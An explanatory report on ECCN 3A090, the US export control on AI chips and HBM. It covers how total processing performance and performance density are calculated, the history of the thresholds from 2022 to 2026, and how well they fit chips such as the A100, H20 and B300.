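# ECCN 3A090: how the US performance thresholds for AI chips were set and how well they fit newer chips

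## What ECCN 3A090 controls

Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 is an entry on the US Commerce Control List, a list of goods, software and technology whose export may need government permission. It covers high-performance chips of the kind used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and, since December 2024, the fast memory that sits beside them. Whether a chip falls under the entry depends mainly on a few performance numbers. Anyone shipping such a chip to China, or to a number of other countries, needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers these controls. BIS created the entry in October 2022 and has changed it several times since.

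### The legal framework

The Commerce Control List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also apply to some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan with certain US technology or software can be subject to the EAR. These rules are important for AI chips because most advanced ones are made in Taiwan. BIS (2022) added a foreign direct product rule for advanced computing when it created 3A090.

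According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a foreign data center even if it could not lawfully import them. BIS did not narrow this gap until November 2026.

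An ECCN is a five-character code. The 3 in 3A090 stands for electronics and the A for hardware, as opposed to software (D) or technology (E); the last three digits identify the entry. Each entry describes the items it covers, gives the reasons for control, and lists any license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual license. The main reason for control in 3A090 is "regional stability". A second reason, anti-terrorism, adds a license requirement for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. To find out whether a shipment needs a license, an exporter classifies the item and checks its reasons for control against the destination.

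This license requirement determines only whether an exporter must apply for a license. BIS then judges the application under a license review policy, which can be a presumption of denial, case-by-case review, or a presumption of approval. For 3A090, the review policy has at times mattered more than the requirement. In 2022, BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications for China. A year later, BIS (2023) extended the license requirement to many more countries but set a presumption of approval for most of them, so sales there needed a license but would usually be approved. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved chips below certain limits, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, provided that the applicant meets set conditions. The H200 remains under 3A090, and an exporter still needs a license to ship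 one to China.

### What an AI chip does

Most of the computation in a neural network, the type of program behind current AI models, consists of multiplying numbers and adding the products. Each artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight and sums the results. The chip does this through multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies A by B, adds C, and stores the result as D. A neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 of these operations. A layer that turns 4,096 inputs into 4,096 outputs takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, and a language model runs many such layers for every word or word fragment it processes. Most of these operations don't depend on each other's results, so a chip can perform many thousands at once. An AI chip is roughly a very large array of multiply-accumulate circuits, plus the wiring that supplies them with numbers.

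BIS has used five hardware quantities in its rules. The first is operations per second, the theoretical peak rate at which the chip can perform multiply-accumulates. Real programs usually run below this rate. The second is bit length, the number of bits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so many chips roughly double their speed when the bit length halves, but they lose some precision. BIS combines speed and bit length into one score, total processing performance (TPP), which is in effect the datasheet's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length.

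A chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. Memory bandwidth is the rate, in gigabytes per second, at which the chip reads from and writes to its attached memory, which holds the model's weights. In most data center AI chips, that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with chips other than its memory. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which have to keep sending each other partial results.

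A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a larger die has room for more arithmetic circuits. A designer can reach a given TPP with a small die from an advanced factory or a larger die from an older production line. BIS divides TPP by the "applicable die area", roughly the area of the chip's more advanced logic silicon in square millimeters, and calls the result performance density.

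### The text in force in December 2026

The thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February 2025 correction that reprinted the whole entry. BIS has since amended other parts of the regulations, most recently in November 2026. A client alert on the November rule from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the performance thresholds in 3A090.

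| Entry | Items | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Processing chips | TPP of 4800 or more; or TPP of 1600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | Processing chips | TPP of 2400 or more and less than 4800, with a performance density of 1.6 or more and less than 5.92; or TPP of 1600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more and less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory | Memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter |
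| 4A090 | Computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips | No separate score; classification follows the chip inside |

A chip with a TPP of 4800 or more falls under 3A090.a whatever its size, and a chip with a TPP below 1600 falls under neither .a nor .b. The classification of a chip between those figures depends on its performance density. A chip with a TPP of 3000, for example, is in 3A090.a if its performance density is 5.92 or more, in 3A090.b if it is between 1.6 and 5.92, and in neither if it is below 1.6. The entry no longer uses interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, and it uses memory bandwidth only in paragraph .c, for memory sold as a separate part.

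ECCN 3A090 applies regardless of the type of processor. BIS's examples include graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic devices and custom-designed chips. Paragraphs .a and .b exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4800, which leaves out many gaming graphics cards. A gaming card with a TPP of 4800 or more is covered, though its seller may be able to use a license exception.

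BIS added paragraph .c, which covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The paragraph uses memory bandwidth density, which is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack. It does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing. In that case, the processor's TPP and performance density determine the classification. The control therefore directly affects a Chinese chip designer that wants to buy separate HBM stacks for its own processors. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, another law firm's commentary, treats the inclusion of HBM as closing potential loopholes in the earlier controls.

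Several other entries depend on these thresholds. Related software and technology, such as chip designs, have their own ECCNs. Some products contain a 3A090 chip but are classified elsewhere on the list, for example because they perform encryption, and since 2023 BIS has identified these products in paragraphs ending in ".z". ECCN 3A991.p covers a much lower tier of chips. BIS set its limits in 2022 at 8 trillion operations per second, or 150 gigabytes per second of data exchange with chips other than memory, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. Chips in this tier are subject only to the anti-terrorism control, so the tier's list-based license requirement does not extend to China.

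### Which destinations need a license

For most of 2025 and 2026, the regulations included a rule that BIS did not enforce. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, while BIS was still collecting public comments.

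Since that date, exporters have again needed a license to send chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The EAR uses these groups to list countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), or are under a US arms embargo (D:5). Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as restoring the 2023 version of the requirement, which left out any country also in Groups A:5 or A:6, two lists of partner countries. Group D:5 has more than 20 members, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan among them.

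For this purpose, the November rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are on none of the three lists. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent to a permitted buyer might then move on to a forbidden one. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in these five countries without a license if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

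An exporter also needs a license to supply these chips to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the receiving office is elsewhere. The November rule applies the same principle to foreign data centers that provide such companies with computing power above a set total. The license requirement for HBM is narrower. In the February 2025 text, it covers only Macau and Group D:5, and it falls under a different paragraph of the regulations from the one in which BIS listed the five new countries.

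In the new rule, BIS replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, a change it attributes in a footnote to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. BIS also uses the new term in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Advanced SI semiconductors" are the same class of chips as before, and the phrase does not imply greater capability.

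### The security reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the original entry by citing the Chinese government's use of advanced computing systems. In 2022 it wrote that China was using them to improve the speed and accuracy of military decision making, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous military systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited weapons design and testing, including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the use of AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights". Supercomputers were as prominent as AI in this justification, and BIS adopted a separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers in the same document.

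In its 2023 statement, BIS gave more weight to AI models themselves. It argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China sought the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also described its approach as "calibrated" and focused on cutting-edge technology, and said it had tried not to undercut US technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade.

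These reasons concern uses, but 3A090 controls chips based on their hardware. The same chip can simulate a warhead or recommend videos, and its TPP is the same for both. BIS came closest to explaining this choice in a neighboring part of the 2022 rule, on American help for Chinese chipmaking. It wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between the civilian and defense sectors, makes it harder to tell which items are meant for restricted uses. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI chips, because a limit on the product is easier to apply than a limit on the purpose when an exporter cannot reliably learn what a buyer will do. This reasoning does not show where the limit should be. BIS said in 2023 that it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which bring in industry expertise, to revise the parameters of 3A090, and that it had rewritten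 the entry partly to simplify the calculations.

### Changes to the numbers

- October 7, 2022: BIS announced 3A090, with a processing performance limit of 4800 and an interconnect bandwidth limit of 600 gigabytes per second; a chip had to reach both.
- November 17, 2023: BIS replaced that test with paragraphs .a and .b, based on TPP and performance density.
- December 2024: BIS added paragraph .c, with its limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter for HBM.
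- January 16, 2025: BIS's original *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added transistor counts, starting at 30 billion, that chip factories and packagers can use to show that a chip is outside 3A090.a.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for China and Macau to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
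- April 7, 2026: BIS (2026) left the performance numbers alone and moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status, which eases the factories' checks, to December 31, 2026.
- November 19, 2026: BIS added a limit of 12,000,000 on the combined TPP that a foreign data center may provide to companies from Macau and D:5 countries without a license.

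## How total processing performance is calculated

An exporter can usually work out a chip's TPP from the maker's datasheet. The formula, in a technical note to 3A090, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. BIS adopted this formula in October 2023 and kept the wording when it reprinted the entry in February 2025.

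The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The speed on a datasheet is therefore normally already 2 × MacTOPS, and the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length. Datasheets give integer speeds in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) and floating-point speeds in TFLOPS (the same for numbers with a movable decimal point), and the formula treats the two alike. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

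The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, A and B. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as a 16-bit operation. The lengths of C and D don't affect the bit length, although many chips keep the running sum in a longer format than A and B.

### The A100 step by step

Nvidia's A100 has 108 processor blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block can perform 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second.

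1. 108 × 1,024 = 110,592 multiply-accumulates per cycle.
2. 110,592 × 1.41 billion = about 156 trillion per second, so MacTOPS is 156.
3. 2 × 156 = 312, the 16-bit speed in TFLOPS on Nvidia's datasheet.
4. 312 × 16 = 4992, which is 4 percent above the 4800 limit in 3A090.a.

This speed comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. In the first generation, from 2017, each core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in a single cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The product has 16 entries and each entry needs four multiply-accumulates, so each core performed 64 per cycle. Later generations handle larger blocks.

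### Which speed counts

BIS counts the highest theoretical speed and assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" (apparently a slip for "manual", repeated in the 2025 reprint). No exporter has to run a benchmark, and anyone with the datasheet can repeat the calculation. But chips with the same peak can deliver quite different amounts of useful work. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a way of metering the computing power users actually receive. It gives Nvidia's H20 a higher value than Huawei's Ascend 910B (0.75 against 0.51, projected from public specifications rather than measured), even though the H20's peak compute is only about 15 percent of the H100's.

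*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that developers can sidestep a measure like TPP with software that gets more out of limited hardware. It cites the Chinese company Tencent, which used such software to train its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Better software doesn't change a chip's TPP, but much of this software would also help a developer with faster chips, so the example doesn't show that TPP ranks the hardware wrongly.

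BIS no longer relies on the maker's own figures when an exporter seeks case-by-case review for sales to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) requires the exporter to have an independent laboratory in the United States confirm the chip's TPP and other specifications before shipment. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

Under the BIS technical note, only a chip's "dense" speed counts, meaning its speed when it performs every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a speed up to twice as high for "sparse" matrices, in which at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Its Tensor Cores have been able to skip those zeros since 2020. The two speeds are easy to confuse for the A100, because its datasheet lists 624 as both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed. Multiplying the sparse figure by 16 gives 9984,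 double the correct score.

When a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. The A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, which would give only 1248, so its TPP is the 16-bit value of 4992. The highest value also applies when a maker lists two speeds for one bit length. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second if it keeps the running sums in 16 bits, and half as many if it keeps them in 32 bits for accuracy. AI developers often want the more accurate sums, and that mode would give a TPP of about 2643, but the card's TPP is about 5285 because the faster mode gives the higher value.

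### Chips with several processing units or dies

Finally, the exporter adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the integrated circuit. BIS does not define "processing unit" in the notes, so it is unclear how to treat chips that contain more than one kind. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that each block of an Nvidia data center chip contains both Tensor Cores and general-purpose arithmetic circuits called CUDA cores, and that both perform multiply-accumulates. The usual A100 score of 4992 leaves out the CUDA cores. Including them at their 16-bit peak of 78 trillion operations per second would raise the score to 6240.

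Nvidia also seems to count only the Tensor Cores. It designed the H20 for the Chinese market under the 2023 rule, and the chip's Tensor Cores alone score 2368, just below the 2400 threshold for one part of 3A090.b. Including the CUDA cores would put the H20 above 2400. This is an inference from the specifications, and BIS has not addressed the point in the notes.

The sum has become more important as chipmakers have begun to build single products from several dies. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest dies were close to that limit, so in its 2024 Blackwell generation Nvidia joined two dies into one processor with a very fast link. Smaller dies are also less likely to have defects.

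The technical notes contain no separate rule for chips that combine several dies in one package, but several parts of the regulations treat the finished package as the integrated circuit. The entry refers to the examples of integrated circuits in ECCN 3A001.a, which already included "multichip integrated circuits" in an old edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List*. In 2025, BIS based its transistor counts on the "final packaged IC". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explains how to add up the areas of chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer combines in one package. On this reading, both dies of a Blackwell chip count toward one TPP. If each die were counted separately, a designer could escape the limit by splitting a chip into two dies and putting both in the same package.

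TPP is added up within a chip package but not across packages. A server with eight A100s contains eight chips with a TPP of 4992 each, and classification does not use their sum of 39,936. When a commenter asked how 3A090 related to an older control on computers, BIS replied that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, while the older measure describes performance across several chips.

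### Why BIS multiplies by bit length

Counting operations alone would make a chip look twice as fast whenever its maker quoted a shorter number format. Gupta and colleagues, citing Nvidia's datasheet, give the A100's Tensor Core speed as 156 trillion operations per second for 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The hardware is the same in both cases. Multiplying each speed by its bit length removes the difference:

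- 156 × 32 = 4992
- 312 × 16 = 4992
- 624 × 8 = 4992

(The 32-bit figure is slightly generous, because Nvidia's format for it drops some digits before multiplying. The 16-bit score is just as high, so this doesn't affect the result.)

The scores agree because wiring that delivers one 16-bit number per cycle can deliver two 8-bit numbers instead, and designers usually arrange the multipliers to match. Every multiplication needs two inputs, so 2 × MacTOPS × bit length is also the number of bits, in trillions, that enter the multipliers each second. TPP can therefore serve as a rough measure of how much data the arithmetic circuits take in, whatever the format. This is an interpretation, not a reason BIS gave.

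The common scale makes it possible to compare a chip built mainly for 8-bit arithmetic with one built for 16-bit arithmetic. Both can be useful for AI. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which Meta's Llama-3-8B language model lost almost no accuracy when its numbers were shortened from 16 to 8 bits. A limit on 16-bit speed alone would miss a chip that ran the 8-bit model quickly but was slow at 16 bits. A limit on raw operations would count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize "Huang's law", a claim about the rapid growth of Nvidia's chip performance, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which they find nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

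The correction isn't exact, because a multiplier for 8-bit numbers needs roughly a quarter of the circuitry of one for 16-bit numbers. A designer favoring short formats can therefore more than double the speed when the length halves. Nvidia did this with the B300, whose 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed. Since the highest value counts, the B300 gets its 4-bit score, which may or may not reflect what the chip adds in practice.

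BIS leaves bit length out of the calculation for ECCN 3A991.p, the lower tier that starts at 8 TOPS. It counts only 2 × MacTOPS, so a chip that performs eight trillion operations per second reaches the threshold whether those operations are 4-bit or 16-bit.

Short number formats had also caused trouble in an earlier export control. Until 2006, US regulators rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", which took short operations into account. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group concluded that this measure had not kept up with computer design and rated cheap, widely available machines as highly as specialized ones of greater military importance. The replacement measure, "adjusted peak performance", counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suits physics simulations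 but leaves out nearly all of an AI chip's work, and BIS went back to counting short operations in 3A090.

### Specifications of thirteen chips

The table applies the formula to chips that often come up in the debate over 3A090. The second column gives the dense peak speed that produces the highest score. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second, and interconnect bandwidth is the sum of both directions.

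| Chip | Peak speed in trillions per second (bit length) | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 (16) | 4992 | 826 | 6.04 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 (80 GB) | 312 (16) | 4992 | 826 | 6.04 | 2,039 | 400 |
| Nvidia A30 | 165 (16) | 2640 | 826 | 3.20 | 933 | 200 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 1,979 (8) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
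| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16) | 2368 | 814 | 2.91 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia L20 | 239 (8) | 1912 | 609 | 3.14 | 864 | 64 |
| Nvidia L2 | 193 (8) | 1544 | 295 | 5.2 | 300 | 64 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 661 (8) | 5285 | 609 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 64 |
| Nvidia H200 (SXM) | 1,979 (8) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 (8) | 20,920 | about 2,400 | about 8.7 | 6,000 | 896 |
| Nvidia B200 | 9,000 (4) | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
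| Nvidia B300 | up to 15,000 (4) | up to 60,000 | about 1,600 | up to about 38 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 (16) | 12,032 | – | – | 3,200 | 784 |

Some rows in this table are better sourced than others. Gupta and colleagues' figures support the A100's score, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* gives the H20's speed and bandwidths. The rows for the H200 and MI325X are consistent with BIS's statement that both chips are below its January 2026 limits for case-by-case review. The remaining figures are commonly quoted specifications without individual citations. The die areas are the least certain, especially for products with several dies, and no reliable area is available for the Ascend 910C. The table is good enough for comparing chips, but an exporter classifying a shipment would need the manufacturer's own data.

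The interconnect column lists the main link each chip uses to reach other processors. For the L20, L2 and RTX 4090, this is the ordinary PCIe slot, which connects a card to the rest of the computer. Performance density uses the whole area of each logic die, including any circuits the maker has switched off. The H20, for instance, has about 41 percent fewer active processor blocks than the H100.

Chips with the same TPP can differ in other ways. The A800 is an A100 with slower links between chips, and the H200 is in effect an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but higher memory bandwidth. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as offering three-quarters of the H100's performance, which cannot refer to peak arithmetic speed.

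### How BIS repaired the 2022 wording

The original entry of October 2022 already multiplied the bit length of an operation by trillions of operations per second ("bits x TOPS"), with a limit of 4800. BIS did not define "operation". Several of the 43 responsive comments it received on the 2022 rules concerned this calculation.

One commenter (Topic 24 in BIS's summary) wrote that it was difficult to determine a chip's TOPS because the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The A100, for example, scores 4992 and is over the limit if a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, but scores 2496, little more than half the limit, if it counts as one. Most exporters presumably followed the datasheet convention, but the rule's text did not require them to.

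Another commenter (Topic 23) found the performance calculations unclear and asked for a formula. A third worried that a definition in one of the 2022 technical notes was too broad. The note referred to "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", and the commenter asked whether this covered any kind of data processing, including processing by a component in a network router. BIS answered that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

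BIS worked on the rewrite with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. They considered writing a practitioner's guide to the existing text but decided to change the text and simplify the calculation instead. BIS removed the old entry's four subparagraphs, replaced its five technical notes with four, and renamed the measure TPP. The measure now counts only multiply-accumulates, so a network chip that moves a lot of data but multiplies very little should have a low TPP. BIS also wrote the factor of 2 into the formula, adopting the convention under which the A100 is over the limit.

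The rewrite was less helpful on programmable chips. The commenter in Topic 22 had pointed out that these have no calculating ability until a customer configures them. A field-programmable logic device is a grid of general-purpose circuits that the buyer can turn into multipliers, memory controllers or something else, so its peak speed depends on the design loaded onto it. The commenter suggested a practical manual, or borrowing the measures that other entries use for such devices. One of those entries, ECCN 3A991.d, uses the number of digital inputs and outputs. BIS replied that the new text dealt with the comment, but that text gives no separate method for these devices. An exporter can use the manufacturer's advertised peak speed if there is one, and otherwise has to estimate the largest number of multiply-accumulates that any configuration of the device could perform.

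## How the A100 supplied the 2022 thresholds

The US government first applied limits at the level of Nvidia's A100 in August 2022, in notices to individual chipmakers. Six weeks later, BIS announced 3A090, which applied a similar test to every company's chips. It covered a chip only if it reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on data exchange with other chips. The A100 is 4 percent above the first limit and exactly at the second. BIS did not publish how it derived either number, so the evidence that it took them from the A100 is this match and Nvidia's account of the August notice.

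### The August 2022 letters

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for any future export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. Nvidia disclosed this on August 31 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Mejia quotes the disclosure in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered systems containing the chips, such as Nvidia's DGX servers, and technology for supporting or developing them. According to Nvidia, the government wanted to address the risk of military use.

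Nvidia also said that a future chip would need a license if its peak performance and its "chip-to-chip I/O performance" (interconnect bandwidth) both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". 3A090 later used the same two measures, and it also applied only to chips that reached a threshold on each.

Such a notice is called an is-informed letter. BIS uses it to tell a particular company that named products need a license, without first changing the published rules. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022) says that BIS can send such a letter when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use in any of six countries, including China and Russia, but that it rarely does.

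AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in these chips, reported a similar notice. A spokesman told Reuters on August 31 that new license requirements prevented shipments of its MI250 to China, but that AMD believed its older MI100 was not affected (Nellis, 2022, *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip*). In a later quarterly report, AMD listed both the MI250 and the faster MI250X as needing a license for China and Russia.

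AMD expected no material effect on its business, but Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales in a single quarter. Nvidia also feared that the requirement would delay development of the H100, some of which took place in China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* covers both the warning and a follow-up filing, in which Nvidia said it had temporary permission to continue developing the H100 and supporting the A100.

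The letters applied only to the companies that received them. In a question for BIS's public briefing on the October rule, a computer maker said that companies building servers from these chips had received no letters, and asked how long they could keep shipping. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) is the text of the briefing by the official then in charge of export administration at BIS. It gives October 21, 2022, the day 3A090 took effect, as the final date for shipping such computers to China without a license. So for eight weeks, a server maker without a letter could apparently send an A100 to China without the license Nvidia needed.

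### The two conditions in the October text

The original 3A090.a applied to integrated circuits that met two conditions. The first was that they "have or are programmable to have" a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all inputs and outputs. The second was that they reach 4800 in at least one of four calculations of arithmetic speed, numbered a.1 to a.4.

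The transfer rate left out data exchanged with "volatile memories", which lose their contents when the power goes off and include both HBM and the memory on graphics cards. Without this exclusion, the condition would have removed very few fast chips from the entry. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, exchanges about 1,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory but only 64 with the rest of the computer.

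BIS probably included the words "programmable to have" partly because of field-programmable devices, whose connections depend on how the customer configures them. The words also seem to cover a chip that its maker slowed down with a setting the buyer could reverse.

### How narrowly the test caught the A100

The A100 has 12 NVLink connections, Nvidia's link between chips, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second counting both directions. The total is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. The A100 met the condition because BIS wrote "600 Gbyte/s or more". Kendler's summary described the affected chips more loosely, as those that "exceed" the performance thresholds.

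Read strictly, "all inputs and outputs" should include the PCIe slot, which adds 64 gigabytes per second to Nvidia's headline figure of 600. That brings the A100 to 664 and gives it a little more margin over the threshold.

The A100 scores 4992 on arithmetic speed, above the limit of 4800. Nvidia could have brought the chip below the limit by switching off five of its 108 processor blocks, which would have lowered the score to about 4761. Switching off four would have left it at about 4807.

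The 4 percent margin depends on counting the A100's fastest operations as 16-bit operations, which the 2022 text, read literally, did not do. A technical note set the bit length at the highest of "any input or output of that operation". The A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running sum in 32 bits at the same speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Counting the 32-bit sum as an output would double its score to 9984. But the same note gave 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits as an example of reaching the limit, and Kendler also summarized the limit as "300 TOPS at 16 bits". BIS therefore seems to have intended to count these as 16-bit operations, as datasheets ordinarily do, which gives the A100 a score of 4992. In 2023 it removed the ambiguity by basing the bit length only on the numbers being multiplied.

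### The four calculations, a.1 to a.4

BIS wrote the arithmetic condition to cover types of hardware quite unlike the A100.

- **a.1, processors that execute instructions.** The exporter multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second and added up the results for all the digital processor units on the chip. Graphics processors such as the A100 and MI250 belonged here.
- **a.2, other digital circuits.** The same calculation applied to "primitive computational units" that did not contribute to the speed counted under a.1. An example would be a grid of multipliers with a fixed function, through which data flows without a program directing each step.
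- **a.3, analog and multi-level circuits.** The exporter multiplied trillions of operations per second by 8, so a chip reached the limit at 600 trillion.
- **a.4, mixtures.** If a chip contained more than one of these types, the exporter added the scores together. A chip with 3000 under a.1 and 2000 under a.2 scored 5000 and met the condition, although neither part did so alone.

Paragraph a.3 needed a fixed multiplier because an analog circuit has no bit length. Such a circuit can represent a number as a voltage and a weight as the conductance of a component. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The accuracy of the result depends on electrical noise and manufacturing variation. BIS treated all such operations as 8-bit and did not explain why. Its examples included photonic circuits, which calculate with light,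 and memristors, whose resistance can store a weight.

None of the chips that Nvidia and AMD named in August was analog, so BIS cannot have based a.3 on any of them, although it kept the same limit of 4800. The provision looks like a precaution to stop designers from avoiding the entry by doing the multiplication in analog circuits.

BIS gave no general definition of an operation, but it did supply a rule for counting operations in primitive computational units. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs. This fits an artificial neuron if N is the number of incoming signals. A neuron with 1,000 signals performs 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, or 1,999 operations. But the note also counted every adjustable weight as an input. With 1,000 weights, N becomes 2,000 and the count rises to 3,999, about twice the arithmetic the neuron performs. An exporter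 who followed the note literally could therefore get a score twice as high as the datasheet suggested. The problem disappeared in 2023, when BIS replaced all four calculations with the single TPP formula.

### Why a chip had to meet both conditions

When many chips train one model, slow links between them can slow the training. Suppose eight chips train a model with 10 billion weights, each working on different examples. After every step, they combine their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per correction, one full set is 20 gigabytes. A common method passes the data around a ring of chips, which requires each chip to send and receive about 35 gigabytes per step.

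An A100 can send 300 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so this exchange takes about 0.12 seconds. Over a PCIe slot, at 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, it takes about 1.1 seconds. If the arithmetic for the step takes one second, the slower connection can roughly double the total time. Developers can hide some of the delay, but not always all of it, by starting the exchange before the arithmetic is finished.

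This makes interconnect bandwidth a reasonable sign that a chip is meant for large-scale training. The sign is imperfect because NVLink connects only the eight chips inside a typical A100 server, and traffic between servers uses a separate, much slower network.

BIS did not state this reasoning in the rule. Kendler came close by describing the chips as "capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips", and told the briefing that BIS had kept the measures narrow to limit their effect on commerce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* more explicitly describes the purpose as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which requires combining enormous numbers of chips.

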